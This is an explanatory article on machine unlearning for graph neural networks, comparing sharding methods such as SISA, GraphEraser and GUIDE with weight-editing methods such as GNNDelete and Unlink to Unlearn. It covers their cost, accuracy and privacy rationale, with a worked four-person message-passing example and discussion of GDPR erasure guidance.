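# Model-agnostic and model-intrinsic unlearning for graph neural networks: cost, accuracy and transparency

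## What a deletion request asks of a graph neural network

Graph unlearning means removing chosen records and their influence on a trained model, when that model is a graph neural network (GNN). A GNN computes its output for each record from the attributes of that record and of the records linked to it, which suits it to social networks, payment networks, medical records and citation databases. *A Survey of Graph Unlearning* (Said, Tran and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical case in which a company trains a model on social-network data to suggest new friends, and one user then asks the company to remove their data. Deleting the user's row from the database is easy, but the company also trained the model on the user's friends, and the values the model computed for those friends drew on the user's data.

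### Message passing on four people

A graph consists of nodes, which represent records, and edges, which represent the links between them. Each node has features, a list of numbers describing it, and some nodes have a label, the category the model is trained to predict. In Cora, a citation network often used in unlearning research, the nodes are 2,708 papers, the edges are citations, the features show which words a paper contains, and the label is one of seven classes.

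In a small example, four people belong to a social network, and their friendships form a chain from Ana to Ben to Cleo to Dan. Each person has one feature, weekly hours of cycling, which is 6 for Ana, 3 for Ben, 3 for Cleo and 0 for Dan. The operator wants to predict who would join a cycling club and knows the answer only for Ben and Dan, so only they have labels.

The standard GNN for such a task is the graph convolutional network (GCN). Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, define one layer of it as

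$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(S\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right), \qquad S = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$$

$H^{(l)}$ is a table with one row per node, holding the representations that enter layer $l$, and $H^{(0)}$ is the features $X$. The matrix $S$, built from $\tilde{A}$ and $\tilde{D}$, sets how much each node's representation contributes to every other's. $\tilde{A}$ has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and on the diagonal, so that each node's own representation is included. $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix of the row sums of $\tilde{A}$, which equal each node's number of neighbours plus one. $W^{(l)}$ holds the trainable weights, which all nodes share. The function $\sigma$ is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

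For a single node this means the following. Node $i$ takes the value of each neighbour $j$, multiplies it by $1/\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}$, where $d$ counts neighbours, and adds the results to its own value divided by $d_i+1$. This step is message passing. Ben has two friends, so his $d+1$ is 3; Cleo's is also 3 and Ana's is 2. Ben therefore weights himself and Cleo by 1/3 each, and Ana by $1/\sqrt{6}$, about 0.408. With $W$ set to 1 to keep the sum simple, his value after one layer is

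$$0.408 \times 6 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 3 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 3 \approx 4.45$$

More than half of that comes from Ana. In the second layer Cleo takes a third of Ben's 4.45, so about 0.82 of Ana's cycling ends up in the representation of Cleo, who does not know her. *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) states the general rule that after $k$ layers a node has information from all nodes up to $k$ hops away.

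### Three kinds of deletion

The effect depends on what Ana asks to delete. Node deletion, as Said and colleagues define it, removes her features and all her links. Edge deletion removes a link but keeps both people in the graph; a user may want a past interaction gone and still keep the account. Feature deletion keeps every link and blanks the feature values, for instance by replacing them with zeros. The table shows each person's value after two layers, with all weights still at 1.

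| | All data | Ana's feature set to zero | Ana–Ben edge removed | Ana removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3.93 | 1.43 | 6.00 | – |
| Ben | 3.87 | 1.83 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| Cleo | 2.65 | 1.83 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Dan | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.52 | 1.52 |

Deleting Ana's feature affects nodes up to two steps away, as the rule predicts, so Dan's value doesn't change. Deleting the edge or the node does change Dan's value, three steps away, because of the normalisation. When Ben loses a friend, his $d+1$ falls from 3 to 2, and the weight on his value in Cleo's update rises from 0.333 to 0.408. So in a GCN the "$k$ layers, $k$ steps" rule holds for features, but the effect of a change to the links can travel one step further. A variant that divides only by the receiving node's own count does not have this extra step. Here, deleting Ana has the same effect on Ben, Cleo and Dan as deleting only her friendship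 with Ben, but in the second case Ana stays in the graph with her six hours and no friends.

Definitions of a deletion request vary slightly between papers, which matters when comparing results. *Certified Graph Unlearning* (Chien, Pan and Milenkovic, 2022) removes a node's label along with its features when deleting features. The feature experiments in *Certified Signed Graph Unlearning* (2025) remove only some feature dimensions from selected nodes. *Closed-Form Node Classification with Exact Graph Unlearning* (2026) adds requests to delete labels alone or whole subgraphs. Where the training set consists of many separate graphs, such as molecules, a request may cover entire graphs. This is the easy case for message passing because no messages pass between graphs.

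On real graphs, deleting a small share of the edges can affect most of the nodes. In *Lethe*, a benchmark for edge deletion, D'Angelo, Gullo and colleagues (2026) removed random edges from three citation networks and counted the nodes within two hops of them. Deleting 5% of the edges affected 85.0% of the nodes in Cora, 53.1% in Citeseer and 94.5% in Pubmed. A method that saves time by repairing only the affected nodes could therefore skip about half of Citeseer but little of Cora or Pubmed.

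### What stays in the weights

So far the weights have been fixed at 1. In practice, training sets them by reducing the model's total error on the labelled nodes. In the example, that total has two terms, one for Ben and one for Dan. Ana has no label, so she has no term of her own, but Ben's term depends on his value of 3.87, and 2.04 of that comes from Ana. Her cycling hours therefore influence the trained weights.

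Most nodes in the standard benchmarks are in Ana's position, unlabelled but still used in training. Kipf and Welling train on 20 labels per class, which on Cora makes 140 labelled papers out of 2,708, but they use the features of all the papers. In an ordinary dataset, deleting an unlabelled row would not change a classifier trained on the labelled rows, and deleting a labelled row would remove one term from the total error. On a graph, a deletion can also change the error terms of the remaining nodes. Chien and colleagues identify this effect as the main obstacle to reusing the mathematics of ordinary unlearning.

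A deletion request therefore concerns two kinds of trace. The operator can clear the trace in the neighbours' outputs by removing Ana from the graph and rerunning the network, provided that nobody keeps using the old stored values. Rerunning the network does not remove the trace in the weights, and unlearning methods exist mainly for that purpose.

### A linear stand-in: SGC

Several of those methods work only on a simplified network. Wu and colleagues suspected that most of a GCN's benefit comes from the averaging, so they took out the nonlinear function between the layers. The weight matrices then collapse into a single one, $\Theta$, and the model becomes

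$$\hat{Y} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(S^{K} X \Theta\right)$$

where $S$ is the same matrix as in the GCN formula, $K$ is the number of averaging steps, and softmax turns scores into class probabilities. They call it simple graph convolution (SGC). The averaging contains no weights, so it can run once, before training begins, and all that remains is logistic regression, an ordinary linear classifier. The "all data" column of the table above is exactly $S^2X$ for the four friends: with weights of 1 and no negative values, ReLU had nothing to do. Wu and colleagues found accuracy comparable to that of GCNs on citation and social networks.

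SGC gives deletion a definite target because its training problem has a unique optimum once the usual penalty on large weights is added, as Chien and colleagues do. Two training runs of a GCN from different random starting points can end at different weights, which leaves open what a deletion should aim for. SGC still mixes neighbours' features, however, so deleting one node's features can alter every row of $S^KX$ if $K$ is large enough. Results proved for SGC also do not automatically carry over to deeper networks. D'Angelo and colleagues note that two of the best-known methods with guarantees, the one in *Certified Graph Unlearning* and its successor in *Scalable and Certifiable Graph Unlearning* (2024), run only on linear models.

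### The retrained model as the standard

The most direct way to fulfil a deletion request is to delete the records, discard the model and train a new one on the remaining data with the same procedure. Many papers call this retrained model the gold model, and it is the standard for nearly every method. One family of methods tries to reach that standard with less computation by splitting the data in advance and retraining only the part that a deletion affects. The other changes the weights of the trained model.

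Training involves chance, so retraining twice need not give the same weights, and unlearning has to be compared with retraining by the distribution of outcomes. Unlearning is exact if its result has the same distribution as retraining without the deleted records, and approximate if it only aims to come close. Certified unlearning is approximate unlearning with a proved limit on the gap, expressed by two numbers, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. For any set of possible weights, the probability of landing in it after unlearning must be at most $e^\varepsilon$ times the probability after retraining, plus $\delta$, and the same must hold with unlearning and retraining swapped. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor $e^\varepsilon$ is about 1.105. If both numbers are zero, unlearning is exact.

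An approximate method without a certificate may come just as close to retraining in practice, but it lacks the proof. Chien and colleagues also point out that a model trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the result, satisfies the definition without any update. Differential privacy reduces accuracy, however, and for GNNs the loss is steep even when the protection covers a single node or edge, so operators might prefer to train normally and handle deletions as they come.

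### Why anyone deletes

The best-known reason is legal. Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay". The right applies on any of six grounds, including when the person has withdrawn consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for processing the data, when it processed the data unlawfully, or when it no longer needs them for the original purpose. There are five exceptions, including for freedom of expression, legal claims, and research that the erasure would seriously impair.

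The article covers personal data but does not use the words "model" or "training", and it leaves others to decide whether a set of weights contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, addressed this question in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It considers that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and that regulators have to judge case by case whether a model is anonymous. If an organisation trained a model on unlawfully processed data, a regulator may order it to erase part of the dataset or, where that is not possible, the whole dataset or the model itself. The regulator may take into account that the organisation could retrain the model instead.

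In *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), the French regulator CNIL extends the right to erasure to models that are not anonymous. It treats retraining as an appropriate response to an erasure request, to be considered whenever it is not disproportionate. An organisation may collect several requests and retrain periodically. It normally has one month to respond, and up to two more if the requests are complex or numerous. CNIL also acknowledges that, with the techniques available in 2024, an organisation generally cannot tell which weights correspond to a particular person.

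None of this guidance deals with graphs, where it is hard to define what a deletion should cover. Ana's friendship with Ben is a fact about both of them, so removing her node also deletes information about him.

Other records must be erased even if nobody asks, because Article 17 makes it a ground for erasure that data are no longer necessary for their purpose. A growing citation or customer graph therefore keeps producing outdated entries to erase. Organisations find this hard even in plain databases. In the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), 32 regulators report on the answers of 764 organisations. They rated overall compliance "average" and listed retention periods and back-ups among the recurring problems.

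The third reason for deletion, largely unrelated to privacy, is to undo an attack. Said and colleagues describe attackers who insert false nodes, edges or features to make the model produce errors. An operator who finds these insertions wants to remove their effect while keeping the rest of what the model learned. Here the retrained model can be the wrong standard, because retraining on data that still contain undetected manipulations reproduces the damage.

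### Cost, accuracy and evidence

A deletion method is judged partly on the time and memory it uses and on its accuracy on the remaining data. Its time and memory use is always compared with that of retraining, since a method slower than retraining has no purpose. For accuracy, the aim is to match the retrained model.

The last requirement is evidence that the records are gone, which good accuracy cannot provide. D'Angelo and colleagues retrained models after deleting up to half of all edges, and on most datasets accuracy changed by less than five percentage points. On such data, an operator could leave the old model unchanged and report nearly the same accuracy as one who had deleted the records and retrained. So researchers attack the model to test whether its outputs still reveal that a record was in the training data or that two nodes once shared an edge. Under the GDPR's accountability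 principle, an organisation must also be able to demonstrate that it complied.

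## Which methods are called model-agnostic and which model-intrinsic

Researchers use several names for the two families of unlearning methods. *GraphMU* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) calls a method model-agnostic if it splits the training data in advance, and model-intrinsic if it adjusts the weights of a trained model. The paper is about repairing poisoned models, which are trained on data that an attacker has manipulated, and it classifies earlier methods in one paragraph of its literature review.

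### The division in the GraphMU paper

Wu, Cao and colleagues give GraphEraser and SAFE as examples of model-agnostic methods. Both build on SISA (sharding, isolation, slicing and aggregation), in which an operator divides the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' predictions. When a deletion request arrives, the operator retrains only the model whose shard held the record. Wu, Cao and colleagues write that this approach weakens the combined model and requires more computation than normal training. Their model-intrinsic examples are CEU (certified edge unlearning), GNNDelete and GraphEditor. They consider these methods efficient, but object that the methods "lack transparency" and do not suit poisoned GNNs.

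The GraphMU paper does not test any of this. It attacks a GCN on four citation networks, repairs it with GraphMU and compares the time only with retraining. It runs none of the five methods above, and compares GraphMU with SAFE and GNNDelete only in words.

They also do not define transparency. They may mean that an outsider can follow the deletion. With shards, an operator can point to the part of the data that held the record and to the new model that replaced the old one. After a weight edit, the operator can show only the new weights. By that definition, GraphMU would not be transparent either, because it also changes the weights, yet Wu, Cao and colleagues describe it as transparent.

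They also give no reason to expect model-intrinsic methods to fail on poisoned models. *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories* (2024) introduces Cognac, a method for making GNNs forget manipulated or mislabelled data, and compares it with GNNDelete because one of GNNDelete's stated aims is to remove incorrect data. Experiments are needed to show whether GNNDelete does this well.

### An older survey with three categories

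The two terms are older than the GraphMU paper. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2022) had already sorted unlearning methods for all kinds of models into model-agnostic, model-intrinsic and data-driven ones. Wu, Cao and colleagues do not cite the survey, so they may have taken the terms from elsewhere, but it is the natural place to check what the terms mean.

In the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, a model-agnostic method is one that applies to different models. Its proofs may cover only linear models, as long as the core idea also gives practical results on complex ones. A model-intrinsic method suits one type of model, such as decision trees or Bayesian models. The third category, data-driven methods, works through the training data and includes data partitioning methods such as SISA and SAFE. Wu, Cao and colleagues leave out this category, and the methods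 they call model-agnostic fall into it.

In certified removal, the operator calculates a change to the model's weights and masks the remaining error with random noise. Nguyen and colleagues list this approach as model-agnostic, but Wu, Cao and colleagues class CEU, a certified method for unlearning edges, as model-intrinsic.

The survey's own categories also overlap. Nguyen and colleagues mention influence functions, which estimate how much a record shifted the trained weights, in all three. They appear under certified removal, which counts as model-agnostic, under methods for linear models, which count as model-intrinsic, and under "data influence", which counts as data-driven. The survey also lists being model-agnostic among the qualities that a good unlearning method should have. The label can therefore classify a method or recommend it, which may explain why so many developers claim it.

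Other writers have since divided the field differently. *Machine Unlearning for Traditional Models and Large Language Models* (2024), a short survey, has two main categories, data-driven and model-based, and puts both model-agnostic and model-intrinsic methods in the second. In *Layer Attack Unlearning* (2023), "data-driven" covers methods that prepare for deletion during training, such as SISA, and "model-agnostic" covers fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further. This is nearly the reverse of the GraphMU paper's usage.

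Many graph researchers don't use the terms "model-agnostic" and "model-intrinsic". Said and colleagues divide the field into exact and approximate unlearning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Inversion Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, divide methods into retrain-based and approximate. *Graph Unlearning via Embedding Reconstruction* (2025) groups methods by whether they use shards, influence functions or further training, with a final group for the rest that contains Projector, a method for linear models.

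Names that describe what a method does are safer, such as "shard-based" for methods that split the data in advance and "weight-editing" for methods that change a trained model.

### Three methods that do not fit their labels

GNNDelete is the clearest example of conflicting labels. Zitnik Lab's *General Strategy for Unlearning in Graph Neural Networks* presents it as a "model-agnostic layer-wise operator" that works with any GNN. Wu, Cao and colleagues call it model-intrinsic in their literature review, but model-agnostic a few pages later when they compare it with GraphMU.

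According to Zitnik Lab, GNNDelete freezes the trained weights and trains small additional matrices that transform the output of each layer. "Weight-editing" is therefore a loose description. The model file still contains whatever the original weights learned from the deleted records, and anyone who can remove the added matrices gets the old model back. *GraphGuard* (2023) makes a related objection, that GNNDelete needs an extra block to store the unlearning data, which makes it less practical for companies that host models for customers.

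A different problem with SAFE is that it was not designed for GNNs. *SAFE: Machine Unlearning with Shard Graphs* appeared at a computer vision conference, and its graph shows how the shards depend on one another, so the training data need not be a graph.

A sharding scheme such as SISA has to be adapted for GNNs because randomly splitting the training data cuts the edges between shards. In *Graph Unlearning* (2021), Min Chen and colleagues warn that this destroys the graph's structure and may greatly reduce accuracy. Their method, GraphEraser, divides the graph so that the shards preserve its structural properties. GraphEraser works with different GNNs, but its way of splitting the data is specific to graphs.

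GraphMU is the last method whose label doesn't match the definition. To repair a model, an operator fine-tunes its weights on a cleaned part of the graph around the manipulated records, which is model-intrinsic by the definition in the paper's own literature review. Wu, Cao and colleagues nevertheless call GraphMU model-agnostic, and contrast it with earlier approximate methods for graphs, which they describe as "always model-specific". They use "model-agnostic" there to mean that the procedure would work on any GNN. It may well, since fine-tuning needs nothing special from the architecture, but they tried it only on a GCN.

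### Two questions in place of one label

Most of the confusion comes from using the same pair of terms to describe both whether the operator must build a method in before training and whether the method works on any GNN architecture. Shard-based and fine-tuning methods can both work on any architecture, but only a shard-based method has to be in place before training.

The answer to the first question is often enough to choose a method. Suppose an operator has an ordinary trained GNN and receives Ana's deletion request. Switching to a shard-based method would mean training every shard model from scratch, and the operator could leave Ana out of that training. The method would start to save computation only with the next request.

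As part of a benchmark, *Is Graph Unlearning Ready for Practice?* (Jain, Kalvani and colleagues, 2026) classifies twelve methods by whether they work across architectures and whether they are "post-hoc" (applied to a finished model) or "train-time". The table below rearranges these entries. The paper does not cover GraphMU or Unlink to Unlearn, so the last two rows follow the papers that introduced those methods. CEU, GraphEditor and SAFE are also missing from its list.

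| Method | What the operator does on deletion | Built in before training? | Works on any GNN architecture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphEraser, GUIDE | Retrains the affected shards | Yes | Yes |
| Certified Graph Unlearning, ScaleGUN | Calculates a weight change | Yes | No, linear models only |
| Projector | Projects the weights onto a subspace unrelated to the deleted records | Yes | No, linear models only |
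| GIF, IDEA, GST | Calculates a weight change | No | Yes |
| ETR | Calculates a weight change and trains further | No | Yes |
| MEGU, Cognac | Trains the model further | No | Yes |
| GNNDelete | Trains added matrices | No | Yes |
| GraphMU | Fine-tunes on a cleaned part of the graph | No | Probably, tested only on a GCN |
| Unlink to Unlearn | Drops the edge when running the model | No | Probably, tested on three architectures |

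ScaleGUN, from *Scalable and Certifiable Graph Unlearning*, edits weights, as do Certified Graph Unlearning and Projector. Jain and colleagues nonetheless count all three as train-time methods, because the operator must have chosen the right kind of linear model beforehand.

They also record which methods come with a guarantee. All five train-time methods do, and none of the seven post-hoc methods does. Only GraphEraser and GUIDE combine a guarantee with a free choice of architecture, and Jain and colleagues stress that the guarantee for these two depends on training a separate GNN for each shard.

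Some of these entries are judgements, though. Jain and colleagues describe IDEA as certified but list it as having no guarantee, apparently because the noise it adds leads to large error bounds on large graphs. They also list GST as having no guarantee, whereas *GraphGuard* describes it as having provable performance guarantees.

According to Jain and colleagues, an operator cannot continue training a model on new data after using GNNDelete, GIF, IDEA or Projector, which matters if the graph keeps growing. Their main explanation is that some methods add layers to the network. That accounts for GNNDelete, but GIF and IDEA keep the original architecture, so the reason must be different for them.

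### Unlink to Unlearn

The last row of the table is a borderline case, because the operator neither splits the data nor touches the weights. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Unlink to Unlearn*, arrived at the method while studying a fault in GNNDelete. After they used GNNDelete to delete 5% of the edges, the predicted probability fell for 92.4% of the edges that were supposed to stay. They blamed the objectives used to train the added matrices and removed them. What remained was a single step:

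$$h' = \mathcal{M}^*(G_r;\, \theta^*)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^*$ is the trained GNN, $\theta^*$ its original weights, $G_r$ the graph without the deleted edges, and $h'$ the resulting node representations. The operator removes the edge and runs the trained model on the remaining graph. In the four-friends example, this gives the column for the removed Ana–Ben edge. Removing an edge takes the same short time for a graph of any size.

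Most of a GNN's weights belong to the part of each layer that updates a node's own representation, and that part does not use edges directly. Tan and colleagues therefore argue that blocking the messages across a deleted edge is enough to remove its influence from the model.

The argument has a gap, because rerunning the network on a smaller graph leaves the trace in the weights.

Their experiments suggest this trace may often be small. They trained models to predict missing links on four datasets with three architectures each, deleted a random 5% of the edges and compared the results with those of retrained models. They scored predictions by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average gap between Unlink to Unlearn and the retrained model was 0.001. On one citation network with a GCN, the retrained model scored 0.967, Unlink to Unlearn 0.965 and GNNDelete 0.922.

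A membership inference attack tries to tell from a model's outputs whether a record was in the training data. The attack's score against Unlink to Unlearn differed from its score against the retrained model by 1.58% on average, compared with 5.53% for GNNDelete and 4.40% for GIF.

These results fit D'Angelo and colleagues' earlier finding that retraining without many of the edges barely changes accuracy. Tan and colleagues suggest that removing a small number of edges might have little influence on the weights, and leave the matter to future research. But they deleted edges at random and at most 5% of them, and the attack uses only outputs, which is where dropping an edge has its effect. Someone with access to the weights could run other tests.

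The method therefore works better as a baseline than as a response to an erasure request. It takes almost no computation, so a weight-editing method for edges should come closer to the retrained model to justify its extra computation. But it leaves the model file unchanged, so if the weights have absorbed personal data, which the EDPB considers possible, the file still contains those data.

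## Training in shards and retraining only the affected one

In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) designed SISA for images, purchase records and other data whose records aren't linked to each other. The operator splits the records at random into equal shards and trains a model on each shard independently. Within each shard, the operator adds the data in slices and saves the weights before adding each new slice. The operator combines the models' predictions by majority vote or by averaging their class probabilities. To delete a record, the operator loads the weights saved just before the record's slice was added and retrains that shard's model from there without the record.

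Most of the speedup comes from sharding. Slicing speeds up a single deletion by at most 1.5 times on average, because the later slices take the longest to train and the operator nearly always has to repeat them. Most of the graph methods described below omit slicing.

Bourtoule and colleagues also considered training a small extra model to learn which shard model to trust for which input. It improved accuracy only modestly, and the operator would have to retrain it whenever someone deleted a record it was trained on. They concluded that the step that combines the predictions should not use training data at all, but GraphEraser's does.

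With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA processed 8 deletions from a dataset of purchases 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 deletions from a dataset of house-number photos 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on both datasets. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of images, SISA processed 39 deletions only 1.36 times faster, and top-five accuracy fell by 19.45 points. This measure counts an answer as right if it is among the model's top five. Bourtoule and colleagues attribute the difference to ImageNet having far fewer examples per class in each shard.

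### How many shards a batch of deletions touches

With $S$ equal shards, one deletion means retraining on $1/S$ of the data. For several deletions at once, the cost depends on how many fall in the same shard. A random deletion misses a given shard with probability $1-1/S$, and $k$ random deletions all miss it with probability $(1-1/S)^k$. The average number of shards to retrain is therefore

$$S\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{S}\right)^{k}\right)$$

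With 20 shards, 10 deletions affect about 8 of them and 60 deletions affect about 19. The table gives the cost as a share of one full training run, assuming training time is proportional to the amount of data.

| Deletions | 20 shards, all at once | 20 shards, one by one | 100 shards, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 100% | 18% |
| 60 | 95% | 300% | 45% |

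How much computation sharding saves depends on how often the operator would otherwise retrain. Fully retraining after each of 60 requests would take 60 training runs, and processing the requests one by one with shards would cut that to the equivalent of 3. But CNIL accepts that an organisation may collect requests and retrain periodically. Without shards, that takes one full training run per batch, so for a batch of 60 requests the shards save only 5%. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise report that the gain disappears at about three requests per shard. They expect most operators to stay below that limit, citing evidence that only about one record in a million becomes the subject of a request.

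With more shards, each deletion takes less retraining, but each model is less accurate. On their simple datasets, Bourtoule and colleagues saw accuracy fall by more than five points once they went beyond 20 shards. A graph with few labels can be split into even fewer shards before accuracy suffers. Splitting Kipf and Welling's 140 labelled Cora papers over 20 shards would leave seven per shard, or one per class on average. The GraphEraser and GUIDE experiments avoid this problem by training on 80% of the nodes with their labels, so an operator with few labels should probably expect worse results.

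The formula also assumes that people leave at random. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest that an operator who can predict who will ask for deletion should group those people in a few shards. They warn that this may harm fairness, because the people most likely to leave may be those the model already treats badly. On a social network, putting friends in the same shard could also concentrate deletions, without any prediction. If ten friends in one shard quit together, the operator retrains one model instead of eight.

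### Why random splitting damages a graph

A message can pass along an edge during training only if both ends are in the same shard. A random split into 20 equal shards keeps about one edge in 20. Cora has 5,278 distinct edges, so about 264 would remain. The average node would go from almost four neighbours to about 0.2, and a node with four neighbours would have an 81% chance of losing them all. Most nodes in each shard would have no neighbours to receive messages from.

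Splitting the graph can also leave a shard without labels. If the operator puts Ana and Ben in one shard and Cleo and Dan in the other, the split cuts only the friendship between Ben and Cleo, and each shard has one labelled person. If a random split puts Ana with Cleo and Ben with Dan, it cuts all three friendships, and Ana and Cleo's shard has no label to train on.

Even the better split makes Cleo's model less accurate, because it cuts the link between Ben and Cleo. In the full graph, part of Ana's cycling hours reached Cleo through that link. Now none of them do, so Cleo's model needs no retraining when Ana leaves. If Ben and Cleo ask the operator to delete their friendship, almost no work is needed, because neither model ever used it.

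### GraphEraser

In *Graph Unlearning*, Min Chen and colleagues replace the random split with one that keeps neighbours together. One way to do this is label propagation, in which every node starts in a random shard and repeatedly switches to the shard most common among its neighbours. On Cora's 2,166 training papers, this gave shards of between 2 and 113 papers. Uneven shards are a problem because a deleted record is most likely to be in a large shard, which takes the longest to retrain.

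Their solution is to cap the size of every shard at the average, rounded up, and to let the nodes with the strongest claim to a place go first. The version based on label propagation, called BLPA, works like this:

1. Assign every node to a random shard.
2. For each node, count how many of its neighbours are in each shard.
3. List all pairs of a node and a possible shard, with the highest counts first.
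4. Go down the list and move each node to the listed shard if there is room. Once a node has moved, cross out its other entries.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no node moves, or for at most 30 rounds.

BLPA uses only the edges, while the other version, BEKM, also uses the features. A pretrained GNN first turns each node into 32 numbers that reflect its features and its neighbourhood. The operator then picks random centres, one per shard, and goes through all the node-centre pairs from closest to farthest, assigning each node to the first centre whose shard has room. Each centre then moves to the average of its nodes, and the process repeats. This method is rough but much faster than solving the assignment step as a matching problem. On Physics, a network of 34,493 co-authors, BEKM took 480 seconds and the matching method took about 11 days.

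After training one GNN per shard, the operator learns how much weight to give each of them:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{v}\left[L\left(\sum_{i=1}^{S} w_i F_i(v),\; y_v\right)\right] + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{S}|w_i|$$

Here $F_i(v)$ is the prediction of shard model $i$ for training node $v$, $y_v$ is the node's true label, $w_i$ is the weight of model $i$, and $L$ measures the error of the combined prediction. The last term discourages overfitting. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1. This step uses training nodes, which Bourtoule and colleagues advised against, so the operator has to relearn the weights if one of those nodes is deleted. To make that rare, Min Chen and colleagues recommend learning the weights from 10% of the training nodes or 1,000 nodes, whichever is fewer.

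"Graph Unlearning" tested GraphEraser on five citation and co-author networks with four kinds of GNN, using between 20 shards (Cora and Citeseer) and 100 shards (Physics), and timed 100 separate deletions. According to the abstract, GraphEraser was between 2.06 and 35.94 times faster than full retraining. The per-dataset results start higher, at 3.08 times for Citeseer, 4.16 for Cora, 5.40 for Pubmed, 19.25 for the CS co-author network and 35.9 for Physics. All of these are far below the number of shards, which would be the speed-up for one deletion if training time were proportional to the amount of data. Training a network on 100 papers probably takes some time that doesn't shrink with the data.

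They measured accuracy with the F1 score, where 1 is perfect. The largest gain over a random split was 62.5%, for a GCN on Citeseer, where the score rose from 0.277 to 0.450. But even the fully retrained GCN reached only 0.493 there, while Li, Zhang and colleagues report about 0.72 for the same combination in *Community-Centric Graph Unlearning*, though with a slightly different F1 score. So the largest gain comes from a setting where the GCN performed poorly even without sharding. The result for a GCN on Cora is more representative, with 0.509 for the random split, 0.676 for BLPA and 0.739 for full retraining. BLPA's score on Cora depends heavily on the learned weights, and was only 0.319 with a simple majority vote.

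On Pubmed, by contrast, three of the four GNNs did about as well with a random split, BLPA or BEKM as with full retraining. To find out why, Min Chen and colleagues trained a plain neural network on the features alone, without edges. It did about as well as the GNNs on Pubmed, CS and Physics, but on Cora it scored 0.657 against 0.823 for GAT, one of the GNNs. They recommend running this comparison first and splitting at random if the gap is small. In that case, though, the operator might not need a GNN at all, and deleting data from a model trained without edges is an ordinary unlearning problem.

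They also recommend BLPA for GCNs and BEKM for other GNNs, because a GCN's normalisation depends on the number of neighbours, which BLPA preserves better. Their results on CS are an exception, as the GCN scored 0.812 with BEKM and 0.750 with BLPA.

### GUIDE: graphs that gain new nodes

According to *Inductive Graph Unlearning* (Wang, Huai and Wang, 2023), the GraphEraser experiments used the transductive setting, in which the test nodes are in the graph during training without their labels. Every shard included these nodes, so the shard models had far more edges than their own training nodes would provide. A deletion request from one of the unlabelled nodes would therefore affect every shard.

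In the inductive setting, a model must classify nodes that did not exist during training, such as new transactions in a payment network, and each shard has only its own small piece of the graph. Wang and colleagues compared methods on four networks with six kinds of GNN, using a scale where a random split scores 0 and full retraining scores 100. GraphEraser scored 20 with BLPA and 24 with BEKM.

Their method, GUIDE, changes all three stages. It splits the graph into shards that are as close as possible to equal in size and to the whole graph's mix of labels, which rules out a shard like Ana and Cleo's. Among such splits, it looks for one that cuts few edges. The faster of its two splitting algorithms took 0.24 seconds on Cora, compared with 5.41 for BLPA.

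The operator then repairs the shards by giving each node invented neighbours in place of those it lost. An invented neighbour's features are all zeros, a copy of the node's own features, or that copy multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. In the shard with Ana and Ben, Ben would get one invented friend in place of Cleo. Even if that friend's features are all zeros, Ben has two friends again, so he gives Ana a weight of 0.408, as in the full graph, instead of 0.5. On Cora, using randomly scaled copies recovered about 74% of the accuracy that the real missing neighbours would have restored.

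The operator combines the predictions by weighting each shard by how similar its structure is to that of the graph to be classified, so a change in one shard doesn't affect the other shards' scores. This weighting made little difference on Cora, where plain averaging, which has no weights to relearn, came within half a percentage point of it in every comparison.

GUIDE scored about 59 on the same scale, well above GraphEraser but still far below full retraining. On Cora, for example, a GAT reached 66% accuracy with GUIDE and 89% with full retraining. GraphEraser sometimes beat GUIDE with a type of GNN called GIN, which Wang and colleagues attribute to GraphEraser's uneven shards. They also tested GUIDE on Bitcoin transactions, training on the first 30 time steps and looking for illicit transactions in the last 15. In the first eight of those 15 steps, GUIDE nearly matched full retraining.

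The invented neighbours take up memory and slow down training, so GUIDE loses its speed advantage over GraphEraser for large batches. Wang and colleagues also found that retraining all the shards took less time than training one model on the whole graph. This makes sense because no messages are computed along cut edges, and it means the table above may be too pessimistic for graphs.

### Connecting the shards again

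Later methods try to recover what the cuts remove. Li and colleagues (AAAI 2025) replace the separate models with one GNN trained on a much smaller graph. They detect communities in the original graph and turn each one into a single node of the smaller graph. The node's features are an average over the community's members, and its label is the majority label among the most typical members. Two nodes share an edge if the connections between their communities are strong enough. A new person gets the label of their neighbours' community.

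For the CS network, this reduces 18,333 nodes to 1,756. To delete someone, the operator recalculates the affected community's node and its edges, then updates the model on the small graph. On Reddit, a graph of 232,965 posts, deleting 0.5% of the nodes took 50 seconds, compared with 13,056 seconds for full retraining. Setting up the method took 18,144 seconds, longer than one full training run but far less than the 61,220 seconds GraphEraser needed. Accuracy on Reddit was close to that of retraining, but the F1 score of a GCN on CS fell from 0.891 to 0.781.

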